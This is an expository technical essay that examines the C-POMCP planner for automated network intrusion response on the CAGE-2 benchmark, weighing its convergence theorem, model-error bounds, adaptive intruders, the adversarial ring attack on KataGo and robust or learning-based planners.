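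In CAGE-2, an intruder needs about three actions to reach its next machine. If those actions took 29 minutes, the intruder would act about every 10 minutes, and a 15-second search by the defender would hardly matter. If they took 27 seconds, the intruder would act every 9 seconds. It would then act at least once, and often twice, during a 15-second search, so the defender's choice would be based on an outdated state. This problem doesn't show up in the benchmark because the simulated intruder waits until the defender has chosen.

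A defender facing the fastest intruders therefore needs an answer before any long search can finish. The base policy of Hammar and colleagues can answer in a hundredth of a second, and on the standard benchmark it loses only about 2 points more per episode than the full search. A defender could isolate a machine on the base policy's recommendation, then search for the next few seconds to decide whether to restore it.

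## What the convergence theorem promises a network defender

Hammar and colleagues introduced C-POMCP and proved, in their Theorem 4, that the probability that it picks an optimal action approaches 1 as the search time and the number of particles grow without limit. This holds after any sequence of past actions and alerts, and for any finite POMDP with a known causal graph, not only CAGE-2. The paper's abstract describes the resulting strategy as "provably optimal", but the planner they tested met few of the theorem's conditions.

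| Condition in the theorem or its proof | Setting in the CAGE-2 tests |
|---|---|
| The number of particles grows without limit | 1,000 particles |
| The search time grows without limit | 0.05 to 30 seconds per decision |
| The pruning removes only actions that cannot matter | An approximation built from two time steps and a default policy of doing nothing |
| The exploration constant is large enough | 0.5, found by random search |
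| The tree reaches the end of the episode | At most 50 levels, in episodes of up to 100 steps |

### What each gap can cost

Searching longer doesn't make up for a small number of particles, because every simulation starts from one of the same 1,000. In the earlier example, restoring a server was better than removing the malware whenever the chance of root access was above 25%. If the true chance is 26%, the share of particles with root access falls below 25% in about 22% of random draws of 1,000. The planner then chooses removal, and more search only reinforces that choice. The mistake loses 0.04 points here, since the two actions are almost equally good. The loss would be far larger if the particles left out a rare but dangerous state.

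The approximate pruning rules are exact if the default policy they use is optimal. But a defender with an optimal policy wouldn't need a planner, and the default policy in the tests was to do nothing. Suppose, as before, that an intruder has compromised a server, with root access in 400 particles and user rights in the other 600. Restoring the server at once loses 1 point. The defender could instead analyse it first, restore it if the intruder has root, and otherwise remove the malware. If the intruder gains no further rights in the meantime, this loses 2 points in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.8. C-POMCP never analyses a machine that is compromised according to its belief, so it would restore the server however long it searched.

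The exploration constant must be large enough to make large errors as rare as the bandit theory behind UCT requires. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\sqrt2$ is enough, and Hammar and colleagues remark that a large enough constant always meets this condition. With a constant of 0.5 and payoffs that are 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average payoff after 100 simulations falls below its expected value by more than the exploration bonus about 1.6% of the time, whereas the theorem allows this one time in a hundred million. Rewards in CAGE-2 vary by much more than 1. If totals range over 10 points, which is the penalty for one disruption, and the program doesn't rescale them, the constant would have to be about 14.

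The constant is probably low because the search budgets are short. A small constant lets the planner concentrate on promising actions early, which helps when it has only a few seconds. The settings that do best in a 15-second search can therefore fail to meet the theorem's conditions.

The limit on depth matters for long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 38% of the total weight in a 100-step episode falls on steps 51 to 100. The tree can't reach those steps at the start of such an episode, and the planner counts everything beyond the end of a simulation as zero.

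### The borrowed step in the proof

The proof treats C-POMCP as UCT on a tree of histories, which is valid when the number of particles is unlimited. It then repeats the 2006 argument of Kocsis and Szepesvári. To show that large errors stay exponentially rare at each level, Hammar and colleagues cite a lemma from the 2006 work and only outline its proof. Shah and colleagues had questioned this step in 2019.

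The proof is therefore incomplete, but the planner may still converge. The simpler argument given earlier applies to CAGE-2 if the tree has a fixed depth. It extends to hidden states, because a planner that repeats an action forever sees every possible observation from that action infinitely often. It also holds for any positive exploration constant, so the 0.5 used in the tests doesn't prevent convergence in the limit. However, it doesn't give a convergence rate. For a guarantee after a finite number of simulations, a designer could replace the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one, as Kong and Indelman did for POMCP.

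### A bound that starts at $10^{30}$ simulations

The appendix by Hammar and colleagues does give a rate, although it depends on the disputed step. After $n$ simulations, the expected error of the average at the root is of order

$$\frac{K\,T\log n + K^{T}}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions at each node and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The term $K^T$ comes from waiting. An action's average becomes reliable only after the averages below it have settled, and this wait grows by a factor of $K$ at each level.

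| Actions per step | Steps | $K^T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 30 | $10^{30}$ |
| 145 | 30 | about $10^{65}$ |

With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, an error bound above 1 gives no information. For 10 actions and 30 steps, the shortest episode in CAGE-2, the bound stays above 1 until the number of simulations $n$ passes about $10^{30}$. Running that many at 1,000 a second would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$ years.

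Even this figure leaves out a factor of $2/\Delta$ per level, which the notation hides, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best action and the next best. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the wait by 20 at each level, which adds about 36 digits over 28 levels. The rate can't hold for every tree even with this factor, because on a long enough D-chain UCT provably needs far more than $(2K/\Delta)^T$ simulations.

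Yet C-POMCP's scores levelled off within seconds. This is consistent with the bound, which has to cover the hardest problem with $K$ actions and $T$ steps, because CAGE-2 is much easier than that. An intruder's progress in CAGE-2 brings small penalties within a few steps, so even short simulations help separate good actions from bad ones. On the D-chain, by contrast, the rewards lead the search away from the best path at every level.

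The bound measures the error in the planner's estimate of the total penalty. The planner can choose well even while that error is large, because it only has to rank the actions correctly. In a few seconds it builds a shallow tree, so the relevant power of $K$ is closer to the first row of the table than to the third. It also searches again at every step, so it can often repair a poor choice by accepting the penalty for a restore.

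### Why a flat curve isn't proof of an optimum

When a score stops improving, more search at that scale no longer changes the decisions that matter, but a better plan may still exist that takes a thousand times as many simulations to find. In Hammar and colleagues' test in which decoys stop working, POMCP's loss stayed flat from 5 to 30 seconds of search, yet C-POMCP lost about 14 points less with 30 seconds. POMCP was therefore at least that far from the best possible result. Because POMCP never deletes an action, it needs fewer conditions than C-POMCP to converge in the limit.

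Hammar and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their 2025 paper that the shortest search may be near optimal, because their combination of a stored policy and a short search hardly improved on the standard benchmark when it looked further ahead. Their comparison with other methods is better evidence. C-POMCP and a version of CARDIFF-PPO that received an estimated state from a particle filter both lost about 13 points against B-line over 100 steps, as did the combined method. Three such different methods are unlikely to reach the same score by accident.

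They could still share a limitation, such as the reduced list of actions that C-POMCP took from CARDIFF-PPO. Against Meander, the methods no longer agree. C-POMCP's curve is nearly flat there too, but BF-PPO loses over 4 points less in 100 steps. To prove that a score is optimal, a planner would need an upper bound on what any defender could achieve, like those that some of the planners described earlier compute. Nobody seems to have published a useful one for CAGE-2.

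### When the simulator is wrong

Unlimited search finds the best action in the simulator, which may be a bad action in the real network. In the CAGE-2 tests, the simulator was nearly the same as the test environment because Hammar and colleagues built their model from the benchmark's source code. They call it unrealistic for a defender to know the entire model of a real network. In his thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar likewise writes that attackers and defenders often start with wrong ideas about the infrastructure and each other.

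Textbooks give a standard bound on the loss from planning with a wrong model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy according to the model, and let $V^{\hat\pi}$ be its value in the real system, where the best possible value is $V^*$. Then

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the model's largest error in the expected reward of a single step, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest share of probability it puts on the wrong next states. $R_{\max}$ is the difference between the best and worst reward in one step. The factor of 2 appears because the model can overestimate the value of the policy chosen with it and underestimate the value of the best policy.

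With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term multiplies an error by 100 and the second by nearly 10,000. If rewards range over 1 point per step, no policy can lose more than 100 points. The bound compares with that maximum as follows.

| Probability on wrong next states | Bound on the loss (points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 19.8 |
| 0.01% | 2.0 |
| 0.005% | 1.0 |

The square arises because each step brings another chance of a wrong transition, and a single wrong transition can affect every later reward. There is no guarantee for a model that puts 1% of its probability in the wrong place. To keep the loss below 1 point, the error has to be below about one part in 20,000.

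Measuring a network that precisely is impractical. Hammar and colleagues took about eight and a half days to run 24,386 steps of attacks on their testbed. With that many independent observations, the estimate of a 10% probability has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.005 points would take 36 million steps, or 34 years at the same rate, and the network would have changed long before then.

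The bound describes the worst case, and most modelling errors do much less harm, but a small error in the wrong place can still do a lot. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance per step of gaining root access to a server by a route that raises no alert and that the simulator omits, so tests in the simulator would never reveal it. The server stays clean in all of the planner's particles, and the pruning rules forbid restoring a clean machine, so the intruder keeps the server. At 1 point per step, the expected loss over 100 steps is 37 points, almost three times what C-POMCP loses in a whole episode against B-line.

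The 2024 paper by Hammar and colleagues proves that a defender also cannot work out the effects of its actions from a running network's logs alone. The proof uses two models that produce identical logs. In one, the penalty depends on whether the intruder has root access, so securing the machine helps, while in the other it depends only on whether the service is running, so securing the machine makes no difference. To tell such models apart, a defender must already know the mechanism or run controlled experiments, such as the attacks on the testbed. The 2025 paper lists the possibility of a wrong model as one of its main limitations and leaves measuring the effects to future work.

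### Intruders who adapt

Theorem 4 also assumes the intruder's strategy is fixed. The model draws one strategy at random at the start, from a set with known probabilities, and the intruder follows it throughout. The strategy is part of the hidden state, so a planner can infer it from alerts, much as the driver infers a jam from brake lights.

Hammar and colleagues tested this with an intruder that was B-line or Meander with equal chance. With 15 seconds of search, C-POMCP lost 14.43 points over 100 steps, compared with 15.28 for CARDIFF-PPO. But the planner's score is the average of its separate results against B-line (12.98) and Meander (15.87), and the same holds, apart from rounding, at every search time and episode length. The figures look like averages of the earlier runs, so they don't show whether the planner can distinguish the two intruders.

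A real intruder may also change its strategy after watching the defender, which turns the problem into a game. Hammar and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history, is optimal against a fixed intruder. Against an intruder who adapts, a randomised policy can be better. For example, if a defender can protect only one of two servers at each step, an intruder who has learned a predictable pattern will attack the unprotected server and succeed every time. If the defender chooses at random, the intruder succeeds half the time.

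An adaptive intruder can also exploit a sensible rule. If a planner restores a server whenever the chance of root access passes 25%, the intruder can set off alerts there to force restores. One forced restore every five steps would lose the defender 20 points in 100 steps, and each restore would also delete the server's decoys.

### Beating a strong searcher in Go

Go offers the clearest evidence that search doesn't protect a program from an opponent trained to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. They trained an adversary on games against KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. When searching, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of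 assuming an opponent like itself.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary searched 600 positions per move in every row of this table.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
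|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary's lead fell from about 620 Elo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move to about 160 at 10 million, or roughly 40 points per doubling. At that rate, KataGo would need about 16 times as much search again to break even, and 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. This estimate is rough because the last two rows have wide margins of error.

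KataGo's network misjudges rings, so it makes the same error on most positions in the search tree until the search reaches the capture. This is the leaf evaluator's error in the corrected convergence theorem, and more simulations alone don't remove it. Ordinary opponents rarely create these rings, so the weakness didn't show in KataGo's rating.

Repairs worked only until the attacker trained again. An earlier adversary had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too soon. A fixed rule about passing stopped that attack completely, but a new adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the repaired program learned the ring attack. KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The ring adversary won none of its 50 games against one of the resulting networks, which searched only 32 positions per move.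 After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a similar result for other defences. One replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The new program played at professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The paper suggests that the likely cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

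C-POMCP has no trained network, so an intruder couldn't copy this attack directly. But parts of the planner are fixed, such as its pruning rules and the four idle steps at the end of each simulation. Its code and the CAGE-2 simulator are public, so an intruder could practice against a copy. Because the CAGE-2 tests used scripted intruders, they don't measure how much this practice would help. Hammar and colleagues describe extending their later method to an adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

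### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones and judges each action by the worst of them. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* builds this into the backup step of tree search:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat R_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\hat V(s').$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution over next states within a chosen distance of the simulator's distribution. Suppose that in the simulator, removing malware fails 20% of the time and each failure loses 4 points, while restoring the server always loses 1. An ordinary planner chooses removal, which loses 0.8 points on average. A robust planner that allows for an error of up to 10 percentage points in the simulator's failure rate assumes that removal fails 30% of the time. Removal then loses 1.2 points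 on average, so the planner restores the server.

One of the paper's tests was Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes and may slip at each step. The planners' model set the chance of slipping at 30%, but the real chance varied. The robust planners differ in how they measure the distance between probability distributions. Total variation counts how much probability moves, Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves, and the chi-squared measure weighs each change against the original probability.

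| Planner | Success, real slip chance 10% | 30% (model correct) | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

Two of the robust planners did far better than the ordinary one, and allowing for a wrong model explains only part of their advantage. The middle column uses the correct model, so an ordinary planner that had converged should do at least about as well there as any other. The ordinary planner's 10% in that column suggests that it was still far from converging. Another part of the robust planners' advantage may be that caution helps when a search is still noisy.

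A gambling test raises the same doubt. The gambler tries to reach a target sum by betting repeatedly, and when the model gave each bet at least a 50% chance of winning, the ordinary planner tended to stake everything at once. But a gambler who is halfway to the target and wins 60% of bets reaches it only 60% of the time by staking everything, compared with 88% of the time by staking a tenth of the target at a time. In a third test, on when to exercise a financial option, the ordinary planner's average reward fell from about 5 to nearly zero as the real chance of a price rise moved away from the assumed 50%, while the robust planners' rewards stayed steady.

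The worst-case step needs only slightly more computation than an ordinary average, and the error of the value estimate still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. But the proof doesn't show how the constants depend on the number of actions or the depth of the tree, and the test problems are much smaller than CAGE-2. Someone also has to choose the distance, and a large one makes the planner defend against models that could never be true. For example, a defender that expects every removal to fail would restore machines constantly.

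The entropic planner of Santos and colleagues offers a softer version of the same protection. Using its risk measure is mathematically equivalent to planning against an opponent who can change the model's probabilities but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In the malware example, the average loss from removal is 0.8 points, and the risk-adjusted loss is 0.94 when the caution parameter $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1.10 when $\beta$ is 0.2. The planner therefore switches from removing to restoring at some $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

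### Learning while the model is wrong

A defender can also correct its model as it goes. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats network defence as a game in which each player has a conjecture, a probability for each model in a set of candidates that may not include the true one. After each observation, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then improves its strategy by rollout in the conjectured model. The paper proves that the conjectures converge to the best-fitting candidates, and it bounds how much rollout improves the strategy under a conjectured model. On a testbed, the method adapted to a changing environment and converged faster than current reinforcement learning methods.

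The model that best fits the data can still be wrong. Suppose a healthy server raises an alert in 18% of steps, but the defender's two candidate models put the figure at 10% and 30%. The measure of fit that Bayes' rule implies slightly favours 10%. After 1,000 steps, the defender typically considers that model about 4,000 times as likely as the other, although it predicts just over half the real number of alerts. The defender would then treat many ordinary alerts as signs of an attack and restore healthy servers. Adding a candidate near 18% would fix this, if someone thought to include one.

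Learning also takes time, which an intruder can exploit. If the intruder changes strategy every few hours and the defender needs a day of observations to recognise each change, the defender's conjecture is always out of date. To guard against this, the defender could combine the two approaches by planning for the worst case over a wide set of models at first, narrowing the set as evidence accumulates, and widening it again when the alerts stop matching its predictions.
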